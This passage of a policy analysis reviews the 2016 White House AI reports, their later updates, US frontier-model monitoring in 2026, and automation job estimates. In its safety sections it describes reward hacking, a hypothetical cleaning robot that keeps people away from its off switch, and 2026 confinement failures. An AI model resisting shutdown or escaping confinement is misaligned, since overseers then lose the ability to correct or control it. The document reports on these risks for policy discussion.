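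- Researchers solve a specific technical challenge, most often "transfer learning", in which a system uses what it learned from one task to learn others faster. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

Language models have since passed the second and third kinds of milestone. The first is harder to judge. AI now handles a wide range of loosely defined office work, but the council's example was a physical job.

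The report made three recommendations about monitoring AI progress. It recommended that the NSTC's AI subcommittee report regularly to senior officials, especially about milestones, and consider reporting to the public (recommendation 10). It also recommended that the government monitor progress in other countries (recommendation 11) and that industry keep the government informed about its own progress, including how likely it was to reach a milestone soon (recommendation 12). These recommendations did not specify what officials should do when a milestone was reached.

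Recommendation 12 relied entirely on companies' willingness to report their progress. At the time, academics and commercial laboratories did most of the basic research and regularly published it. The council warned that if competition made the laboratories more secretive, monitoring could become harder and public concern could grow, but it proposed no remedy. Voluntary reports are least reliable when a company is close to an important advance, which is when the government most needs them, because the company then has the strongest reason to keep quiet.

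The council mentioned other ways to track progress, such as repeated surveys of experts, prediction markets and analysis of trends in publications and patents. These methods don't require a company's cooperation, but they work less well when companies stop publishing.

It is unclear whether the subcommittee ever made the regular reports. Recommendation 10 left public reporting optional, so officials could have received reports that were never made public. The subcommittee survived the change of administration, and the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) still described it as watching for "important technology milestones".

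### The research plan

The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) was the work of a task force under Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. It has seven strategies, in no order of priority:

1. Make long-term investments in AI research.
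2. Develop effective methods for people and AI to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and social implications of AI.
4. Ensure the safety and security of AI systems.
5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing AI.
6. Measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks.
7. Better understand the need for AI researchers.

The plan left each agency in charge of its own research agenda and budget, so it served mainly as a guide to priorities.

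In the safety strategy, the task force gave four reasons AI is hard to make safe. The world contains too many situations to test them all. A system that keeps learning after its release may change in ways that are hard to predict. Programmers may fail to translate their goals correctly into instructions. People also respond to a system in different ways, which can affect its safety.

Most of the safety research the administration proposed would be useful for ordinary products. It wanted systems that could explain their results, because a doctor needs reasons for a diagnosis. Some older methods, such as decision trees, have explanations built in but are generally less accurate than deep learning. The administration also wanted research on attacks, such as contaminating a system's training data or wearing a prosthetic to fool a facial recognition system.

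The last part of the strategy, a single short paragraph, is about long-term safety. AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", which the task force defined as substantial changes that software makes to itself without human programmers. This makes testing harder, because a test of one version may reveal little about the version that it writes next. The task force called for four kinds of research:

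- Self-monitoring designs, which check that a system's behaviour still fits its designers' original goals.
- Confinement, which keeps a system from getting out while people evaluate it.
- Value learning, in which a system infers what its users want. The cleaning robot might watch its owner put phones on a shelf and wrappers in the bin, and work out the difference without a rule for each object.
- Value frameworks that are "provably resistant to self-modification". Researchers would have to prove that a system's values would remain the same however it rewrote its software.

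The proposal on confinement has aged best, since the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 were failures of confinement.

The first strategy includes general AI as a research goal. The task force wanted systems with the flexibility of human intelligence in learning, language, reasoning, creativity and planning. It reported that most AI researchers thought general AI was decades away, and concluded that achieving it would take a long, sustained research effort.

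The two documents agree on the timetable but differ in tone. The October report treats General AI as a distant possibility for officials to watch for, and says fears about superintelligence should have little effect on policy. In the research plan, General AI is a goal, and self-improving software is a practical problem that researchers can divide into parts. The plan's safety strategy never mentions an intelligence explosion or human extinction, although one of its footnotes cites a survey of responses to "catastrophic AGI risk". The documents are compatible, because the October report also called for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. But the task force didn't say that safety research should keep pace with research towards General AI, or what to do if it fell behind.

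### How much money was there?

The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015 and, by a preliminary estimate, $1.2 billion in 2016. Neither document specifies how much of this went to safety. The report recommended that the government prioritize basic and long-term AI research (Recommendation 13).

The National Science and Technology Council based this recommendation on a standard argument in economics. A company pays the whole cost of its basic research, but everyone benefits from the results, so companies do too little of it. Studies suggested that total research spending was a half to a quarter of the level best for economic growth. The Council of Economic Advisers thought that doubling or tripling research investment across all fields would be worth the cost. The National Science and Technology Council considered AI a good place for a smaller,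 targeted increase, and research agencies said the field could make good use of a large increase.

The research plan supports the case for public research with success stories. In one, DARPA funded a project on software assistants and encouraged its researchers to commercialise the results. They founded a company called Siri in 2007, and Apple bought it in 2010. This shows that public research can pay off, but the task force picked the example because it ended well, so it is little help in estimating the average return.

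The economic argument for publicly funding research is arguably stronger for safety than for AI in general. A company can advertise that its own robot is safer, but if it publishes a method that makes every robot safer, its competitors benefit as much as it does. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, said in his comment to the White House that public funding could help researchers work on safety early, instead of reacting to serious problems after they occurred.

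### What the commenters wanted researchers to study

Several commenters, including Goodfellow, proposed specific research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, of the Future of Humanity Institute, listed four topics he considered "shovel ready", and Alex Kozak of X, formerly Google X, endorsed the five problems from Amodei's paper. The table compares MIRI's published excerpts of their proposals with the safety passages in the two government documents.

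| Research problem | October report | Research plan | Commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Yes | No | Kozak |
| Reward hacking | Yes | Partly, as goals that programmers specify wrongly | Bostrom, Kozak |
| Scalable oversight | Yes | No | Bostrom, Kozak |
| Safe exploration | Yes | No | Kozak |
| Distributional shift | Yes | Partly, as conditions that designers never considered | Kozak |
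| Value learning | No | Yes | Bostrom, Goodfellow |
| Interruptibility | No | Partly, as the user's ability to regain control | Bostrom |
| Confinement and self-modification | No | Yes | None of the three |

The two documents covered most of what the commenters asked for. The main gap was interruptibility, the problem of building a system that has no incentive to resist being stopped. A cleaning robot that gets points for each clean room gets none while it is switched off. If it can learn that people sometimes press the off switch, it may score highest by keeping them away from the switch. The task force wanted users to be able to regain control of a system, but didn't discuss why a system might act to prevent that. Bostrom's institute had already worked on the problem with Google DeepMind.

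### The plan after Obama

The research plan lasted longer than most of the recommendations. The Trump administration asked researchers, companies and non-profit organisations about it and found that every part was still relevant, according to *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. Those consulted wanted more attention to trustworthy AI and to partnerships with the private sector, and the 2019 update added an eighth strategy on those partnerships.

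The Biden administration kept all eight strategies in 2023 and added a ninth, on international collaboration. It wrote that to seize the opportunities of AI, the country "must first work to manage" its risks. It also added the risks of generative AI to the first strategy. The safety strategy now had two headings, "Building Safe AI" and "Securing AI", so long-term safety no longer had its own heading.

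In April 2025, the second Trump administration used NITRD's *Request for Information* (2025) to ask the public how to rewrite the 2023 plan. The new plan was meant to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader in AI" and to cover the next three to five years, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025). The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) promised the new plan again in July, but it does not seem to have appeared. On 20 August 2026, Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026) reported that an AI plan was still due from the White House science office. This may be the same plan.

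### Who monitors frontier AI in 2026?

Intelligence and security agencies are now partly responsible for monitoring the most advanced models, known as frontier models. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which put the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security in charge of a new process for testing these models, according to DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026). The National Security Agency runs the tests, which are classified, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Companies may also give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers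 to allow for this in their schedules.

This improves on recommendation 12, because officials can test a model themselves instead of relying on its developer's account. But the order is mainly about cybersecurity, so the tests may miss other signs of a large jump in ability. Participation is also still voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) noted that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or advance approval for AI models.

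In 2016 the worry was that companies would become secretive, but now the government's monitoring is secret too. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but didn't release the document, the measures it would use or a start date. The White House still hadn't published the framework in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Keeping test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train their models on them. That reason doesn't apply to a start date, and without one the public can't tell whether the testing has begun.

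The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a civilian unit in the Commerce Department, also assesses new models. In November 2026 it was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News wrote in *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the unit's independence.

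On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The same day, he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so the term in its name doesn't mean AI far more capable than people. Mascellino described the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, which includes making sure that the models don't hack other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor should check them again. A committee of independent directors should oversee the arrangement and see that the company fixes any problems.

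The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to the kind of incident that the 2016 rule did not cover. It is weaker in another respect, because none of the four layers, as Mascellino described them, calls for a company to hold back a model if it can't show that the model is safe. The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

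## What did the December report say about jobs?

The October report covered jobs in about half a page. The subcommittee expected AI to eliminate some low- and medium-skill jobs or push down their pay. In recommendation 15, it left the details to a separate White House study. TOP500's *White House Ponders the Ramifications of AI* called this a "glaring omission", though it acknowledged the study was coming. Staff from the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and four other White House offices wrote the December study.

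The December report's central claim was that policy and institutions, as well as technology, determine who gains from AI. It argued that rich countries had used much the same technology for forty years, yet inequality had grown more in the United States than in other major economies. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work had also fallen more steeply than almost anywhere else. The report attributed much of the difference to schools, unions, minimum wages and help for the unemployed. The comparison is good evidence that policy mattered in the past, but weaker evidence about AI, because it covers a period when computers mostly took over routine tasks.

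### Who gains from new machines

Economists call technical change "skill-biased" if it makes skilled workers more productive relative to everyone else, so that employers want more of them and pay them more. Computers had this effect in the late twentieth century, when they replaced filing clerks and switchboard operators and made engineers and managers more productive. Nineteenth-century factories had the opposite effect, because a machine and a few unskilled workers could replace a skilled, well-paid weaver.

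The White House expected AI to continue the skill-biased trend for the next decade or so. It also described a more extreme possibility, "superstar-biased" change, in which most of the gains go to a much smaller group than the highly skilled. For instance, a few companies might dominate their markets, and their owners would take most of the profit.

One passage, however, gives a reason to expect technology to replace skilled workers. Companies develop the most profitable inventions, and employers save more by replacing workers with higher pay. The White House mentioned tax software, which lets less-skilled preparers do some of the work of certified accountants, and imaging systems that reduce the need for medical specialists. Its job estimates did not account for this incentive.

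### Why the estimates ran from 9 to 47 percent

The White House reported that researchers' estimates of the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two ranged from 9 to 47 percent. The high figure comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), and they reached it in four steps:

1. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.
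2. They described every occupation with nine numbers from a Labor Department database, such as how much finger dexterity, originality or persuasion the work takes.
3. They trained a model on the 70 labelled occupations to turn those nine numbers into a probability of automation, and used it to score all 702 occupations in their data.
4. They added up the jobs in occupations that scored above 0.7, which came to 47 percent of US employment.

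Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the rest. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but the researchers could have been consistently wrong. Some of the model's results also differed from their labels. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that they had labelled restaurant servers as safe, while the model gave servers a 94 percent chance of automation. Frey and Osborne wanted the model to correct mistaken labels, but in 2013 nobody could check whether the label or the model was wrong.

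The low figure comes from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The three economists objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used a survey of workers' tasks in 21 countries. Suppose there are 1,000 bookkeepers, and 800 of them also advise clients face to face. If bookkeeping scores above 0.7, Frey and Osborne count all 1,000 jobs as high risk. A method based on tasks might count only the other 200. For the United States, this change of method reduced the estimate from 47 percent to 9 percent.

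The task-based method is more realistic about how jobs change, but neither figure is a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs companies would automate. Arntz and her colleagues warned against reading their figure as a forecast, because companies adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology also creates jobs.

The White House noted that shrinking and closing businesses destroy about 6 percent of US jobs every three months, while other businesses create slightly more. If 47 percent of jobs disappeared evenly over 20 years, that would be about 0.6 percent every three months, a tenth of the normal rate. This comparison understates how disruptive such losses would be, because a waiter whose restaurant closes can apply to the one across the street, but a driver can't do the same if software has replaced drivers everywhere. The White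 House added that much would depend on how fast the losses came and whether they were concentrated in occupations that are hard to leave.

### The figures for low-paid workers

According to the text of the December report, 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31 percent of jobs paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more. The axis of the accompanying chart, however, labels the same three numbers "Median Probability of Automation".

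The figures had first appeared ten months earlier in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Technology and Innovation* (2016), a chapter of the president's annual economic report. The CEA sorted occupations into three groups by median wage and took the median of Frey and Osborne's automation scores in each group. The 83 percent figure is therefore the median score for low-wage occupations, not a share of jobs.

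The median score for a group of occupations can be very different from the share of jobs at high risk. For example, if five low-wage occupations have scores of 0.10, 0.60, 0.83, 0.90 and 0.95, the median is 0.83, but only three of the five, or 60 percent, are above Frey and Osborne's threshold for high risk. If most of the workers are in the occupation that scored 0.10, the share of jobs at high risk is even lower.

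The Washington Examiner's *White House* (2016) had already misread the figure in another way in February, when it reported that low-wage workers had an 83 percent chance of losing their jobs to robots. The error doesn't change the direction of the result. In the OECD study, 44 percent of American workers without a high school diploma had highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree.

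### How many driving jobs?

The CEA itself estimated that self-driving vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs. It multiplied the number of jobs in each driving occupation by a "replacement weight", the share of those jobs that the technology might replace. For example, there were 1,678,280 heavy truck drivers in May 2015, and the CEA gave them a weight of 0.80 to 1.0, which means the technology might replace between about 1.34 million and all of those jobs.

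| Occupation | Jobs in 2015 (thousands) | Weight | Jobs threatened (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678 | 0.80–1.0 | 1,343–1,678 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 827 | 0.20–0.60 | 165–496 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 506 | 0.30–0.40 | 152–202 |
| Self-employed ride-sharing drivers | 364 | 0.90–1.0 | 328–364 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 181 | 0.60–1.0 | 109–181 |
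| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 169 | 0.60–1.0 | 101–169 |
| Total | 3,724 | | 2,197–3,090 |

School bus drivers have a low weight because somebody still has to look after the children. The CEA based the weights on job descriptions, case studies and surveys of existing and planned technology, so they are informed judgements rather than measurements. The weight for heavy-truck drivers matters most because they make up more than half of the total at both ends of the range.

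The CEA cautioned that its estimate didn't subtract any new jobs that self-driving vehicles might create, and that the changes could take years or decades because companies adopt a technology well after it becomes possible. *The Future of Work Part 2* (2016), a post on the blog emptywheel, added that the estimate left out indirect losses, such as jobs at roadside restaurants, and criticized the White House for not estimating how many new jobs it expected.

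### "The End of Work?"

A two-page box in the December report deals with the possibility that AI will replace most human labour. Earlier machines took over physical work or calculation, and people moved to jobs that required judgement. AI might take over intelligence itself, which would leave people with fewer jobs to move to. Society might then have to find some way other than wages to distribute what the economy produces.

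The White House called this scenario speculative and said it had included it to encourage discussion. It gave no probability or date. The policy chapter has only a short paragraph on job losses far beyond historical experience, in which the White House suggests more training, a stronger safety net and government efforts to create jobs. Those measures would help people who are between jobs, but they don't answer the box's question of how people would live if employers no longer needed them.

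The same assumption underlies the White House's view of a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. In a speech reprinted in the December report, CEA chair Jason Furman opposed replacing the existing safety net with one. He thought automation would create good jobs that displaced workers would struggle to get, so the government should help them into those jobs instead of giving up on employment. This objection is sensible if the jobs exist, but it doesn't apply to the scenario in the box or to a basic income paid on top of existing programmes.

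### What the White House wanted to do

The White House grouped its proposals into three strategies:

- **Invest in AI.** The government would fund research, use AI against cyberattacks and fraud, train a larger and more diverse AI workforce, and protect competition. Furman's biggest worry about AI was that there wasn't enough of it.
- **Educate and train people.** The proposals included better preschools, two free years of community college and more apprenticeships. The White House also suggested raising spending on job training from $3 billion to $18 billion a year, which at $6,000 a person would retrain another 2.5 million people annually.
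- **Help workers who lose their jobs, and raise pay.** Unemployment benefits would last 26 weeks in every state, with up to 52 more where unemployment was high. Wage insurance would replace up to half of the lost pay of displaced workers who took a worse-paid job, so somebody who went from $25 an hour to $19 could get up to $3 an hour. The White House also wanted a higher minimum wage, stronger unions and higher taxes on capital gains and large estates.

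The December report argued for training partly by comparing American spending with that of other countries. In 2014 the United States spent 0.1 percent of GDP on programmes that help people find or prepare for work, while other OECD members spent 0.6 percent on average. The American share had fallen by more than half in 30 years. These figures don't show that the programmes work. In the evaluations that the White House cited, employment services typically shortened a job search by one or two weeks. That helps, but it would not be enough for a truck driver who needs a new occupation.

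BuzzFeed News' *Here's What The White House Thinks We Should Do About Automation* observed that the administration had been promoting some of these policies for years. The White House wrote that most of them would be important with or without AI. That made them a safe response to an uncertain forecast, but it also gave opponents of a higher minimum wage no new reason to change their minds.

Congress adopted little of the programme. The research strategy did best, as the National AI Initiative Act, which took effect in January 2021, put the coordination of federal AI research into law. But by the end of 2025 Congress had not raised the federal minimum wage, made community college free or created general wage insurance. A federal judge struck down Obama's expansion of overtime pay in 2017. Congress greatly extended unemployment benefits in 2020 because of the pandemic, but let the extension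 expire in September 2021. It moved in the opposite direction on taxes and the safety net, doubling the estate tax exemption in 2017 and cutting spending on Medicaid and food assistance in 2025.

### The job market ten years later

Truck driving, the largest category in the CEA's estimate, has grown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers* lists 2,044,400 of these drivers in May 2023. officeblues' *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers*, an unofficial copy of the bureau's data, lists 2,062,040 in May 2025, 23 percent more than in 2015. Average hourly pay rose from $20.43 to $28.71, before adjusting for inflation. The CEA gave no date and said the change might take decades, so this growth doesn't refute its estimate.

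The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of heavy truck drivers would rise by 4 percent between 2022 and 2032, about the average rate for all occupations.

The White House warned that the effects of automation would be hard to separate from those of globalisation, weaker competition and past policy. A fall in the number of drivers, for example, would not have proved that AI was the cause. The unemployment rate is a limited measure of automation's effects because it doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work or have settled for a worse job.

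Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI is no better as a measure of its effect. The count could be too high, because companies may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because it leaves out jobs that companies decided not to fill.

The White House also hoped that AI would revive productivity growth. Growth in output per hour had slowed from 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995 to 1.0 percent in the decade after 2005. Even heavy use of AI may not restore the old rate, because a large gain on one task can produce a much smaller gain in total output. For example, if writing code takes 40 percent of a programmer's time and AI halves that, the whole job still takes 80 percent as long.

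The expectation that low-paid workers would be hit first looks weaker than it did in 2016, at least judging by what machines can do. Frey and Osborne expected creative and social tasks to be among the last that machines could do, so most well-paid occupations had a low risk of automation in their model. But language models could write, draw and program before robots could clean a house. Some well-paid occupations are therefore exposed sooner than Frey and Osborne expected, although exposure doesn't necessarily lead to job losses.

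The forecast was partly right, though. Frey and Osborne also put most office and administrative support jobs in the first wave of automation, and many of those jobs pay badly. The White House was more accurate when it wrote that robots' limited dexterity would protect manual work in the near term.
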